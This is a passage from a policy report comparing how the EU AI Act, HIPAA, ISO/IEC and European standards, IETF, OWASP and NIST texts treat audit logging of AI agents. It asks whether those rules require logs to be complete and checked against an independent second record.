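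The contract-renewal agent would not normally be high-risk, because renewing a supplier's contract isn't an Annex III use. If the same company built an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would be high-risk, even if it used the same model, harness and connectors.

The product route covers AI systems that are themselves products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, or are safety components of such products. It applies only if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that features used only for assistance, efficiency or convenience are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Few office agents are likely to qualify this way.

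A company can also become a system provider by changing what an agent is used for. If its personnel department set a general office agent to rank job applicants, the company could acquire the Article 12 and 19 duties for software it didn't write. The amended Act requires the original provider to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A company should check the vendor's terms before giving an existing agent a new job.

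### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards meant to explain them were late. The three logging duties now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, such as medical devices

Systems already in use on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Many agents change so often that they will probably lose this exemption, but it is unclear whether replacing the model alone would count as a significant design change.

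The amendment left the wording of the logging duties unchanged but gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to identify Annex I products for which other EU law offers equivalent protection. The Commission can limit the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 for those products.

### The audit-controls standard in HIPAA

HIPAA's audit-controls standard, section 164.312(b) of the US health regulations, already requires hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. It applies to health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them.

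HIPAA's audit controls standard requires organisations to examine activity as well as record it, which goes further than Article 12 of the EU AI Act. A hospital that logged all activity but never reviewed the logs would not comply. However, the standard doesn't list the events to record, specify who should record them or require a comparison between logs. HIPAA separately requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, but doesn't expressly state that this includes audit logs.

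The standard may still lead to an independent record, because it covers every system that holds patient data. Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's file to draft a referral letter. The hospital needs audit controls on both the system that stores the file and the computer running the agent, so the patient-record system may log the read even if the harness doesn't. The AI Act's duties apply to the AI system, so they don't require this second log.

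HIPAA's requirements still apply when a vendor offers no log of an activity. Anthropic gives HIPAA customers no transcripts for Claude in Chrome, so a hospital that enables it would have to record the agent's work with patient data some other way. The US health department proposed stricter security rules in January 2025, so hospitals should check whether HIPAA's wording has changed.

### The two logging standards

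ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and a model of the information to log, and is meant for use with a risk management system.

National standards bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues cite ISO's project record, which shows that the standard had reached stage 50.20, the start of the final vote, by 28 August 2026. Such votes normally last eight weeks, so the result was due in late October, and ISO may have published the standard by December. European adoption could take longer. In early 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave a planned date of 14 June 2027.

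The European standard prEN 18229-1 has a more direct link to the law. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one includes an annex that maps its requirements to the AI Act. Once the EU has published a reference to the European standard, authorities will presume that systems that follow it meet the parts of the Act it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

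The European draft entered its public enquiry in spring 2026, and by 29 September its official status was "Under Approval". Zhao and colleagues report that they could not read either standard, and the public summaries don't cover how the standards treat missing events. A company that needs to know sooner can buy the December 2025 draft of the international standard through *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of DIN, the German standards body.

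### The IETF, OWASP and NIST texts

*AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), the IETF draft quoted earlier on confirmations, describes in its September 2026 version how agents can identify themselves and obtain permission to act. Zhao and colleagues examined its rules on audit records, which require deployments to be able to "reconstruct agent behavior and authorization context after execution" and require the records to be tamper-evident.

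AIMS also sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action the agent requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect. For the email tx-23, a record with only these fields could include the request to send an email but omit the press address it went to. An auditor would then struggle to match the record to the mail gateway's log.

The draft leaves each organisation to define its own policies and criteria for compliance. It calls for compliance to be assessed on "recorded evidence", which excludes unlogged actions. The draft has no legal force, and its text could still change. Its "MUST" binds only software that claims to implement it.

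In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, which describes common risks and ways to reduce them. According to Zhao and colleagues, its entry on tool misuse recommends that developers log the arguments that AIMS leaves out. Including them would make log entries much easier to match with other logs.

NIST, the US standards agency, released two AI drafts in summer 2026, but neither covers the logs an agent produces in use. AI 300-1 covers documenting datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step or for the rules that determine which tool calls run. AI 200-2 is about evaluating AI systems. A NIST centre also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026, which invited comments but set no requirements.

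Zhao sent NIST comments on both drafts. In one comment, Zhao proposed documenting an agent's tool definitions together with the model version. This could help supply the tool definitions missing from Anthropic's transcripts.

The general aim has broad support beyond these texts. The Singapore Consensus report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, includes auditability and traceable identity among its ten principles for managing risks from agents, but says that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

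### How the texts compare

| Text | Status in autumn 2026 | Completeness, or only recording and integrity? | Who writes the record? | Comparison with an independent record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Law; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Recording of relevant events, and retention | The AI system, by implication | Not required |
| HIPAA audit controls | Binding | Recording and examination | Not named | Not required |
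| ISO/IEC 24970 | In final vote from late August | Recording; public summaries don't mention completeness | Not stated in public summaries | Not stated in public summaries |
| prEN 18229-1 | Awaiting approval | Logging; no public details on completeness | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |
| IETF's AIMS | Early draft | Recording and integrity, so that others can reconstruct what happened | No second writer named | Not required |
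| OWASP Top 10 | Published advice | Recording, including arguments | No second writer named | Not required |
| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | Drafts for comment | Neither; they cover documentation and evaluation | Not applicable | Not required |

The answers for the IETF, OWASP and NIST are based on the analysis by Zhao and colleagues, who propose a second writer as an addition to current guidance.

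### Is general wording enough?

Laws often set a general duty and leave professionals to decide how to test compliance. Accounting rules, for example, can require proper books without specifying which bank statements an auditor should compare them with. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, an auditor must consider whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. An auditor asked to confirm that an agent's log is complete could therefore insist on comparing it with the mail gateway's log.

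General wording also suits a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices. The best independent record might come from a chat service in one case and a hospital's records system in another. A law that named one source could quickly become outdated, and requiring every deployer to keep a second log would add cost and create another store of personal data. The Commission can provide detail through guidelines, which are easier to update. The 2026 amendment expanded the guidelines the Commission must write to include deployers' duties under Article 26.

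This argument assumes that the evidence exists when the auditor asks for it. A financial auditor can write to a bank or a supplier, which has its own reasons to keep records. But no outside party makes a record when an agent reads a file on a laptop. If no rule required the company to turn on file auditing beforehand, the auditor may have to refuse the job or report that the claim cannot be decided.

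An agent may also have no outside auditor. According to the European Union's amendment, outside assessment bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the Annex III uses. A system provider whose agent ranks job applicants would normally assess its own compliance. It could conclude in good faith that the agent can record events automatically, even if the harness discards some of the model's replies, as SWE-agent does.

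If prEN 18229-1 turns out to require only recording and integrity, a system provider could follow it and benefit from the presumption of conformity even if its log omits half of the agent's emails. Authorities could still challenge the system, but they would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

The amended Act penalises incomplete information in one situation. The EU's AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. But this rule concerns the answers, so a company that handed over every entry in a log it didn't know was incomplete might not have broken it.

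*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that Article 12 is more demanding than its wording first suggests, and that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't satisfy it when people and AI share high-risk work. It recommends that logs show how people and the system worked together, because serious failures often come from unclear roles or weak oversight. In recruitment, such a log might show whether a manager reviewed the agent's ranking before rejecting a candidate. This would make the log more useful, but an auditor would still need an independent record to verify it.

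General wording is reasonable in the Act but much harder to justify in technical standards, which are meant to supply the detail. Zhao and colleagues suggest that guidance should advise deployers to name a second writer for each class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. A standard could include this advice without naming a particular product or source, and could limit the second record to the fields needed to match it with the first.

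The amended Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaches can lead to fines. A company building a recruitment agent could use this agreement to secure logs from the model's provider and the hosts of its connectors without waiting for the standards. The duty exempts free and open-source tools, except general-purpose AI models. For an open-source connector, the company would have to keep the log itself or get one from the service the connector calls.
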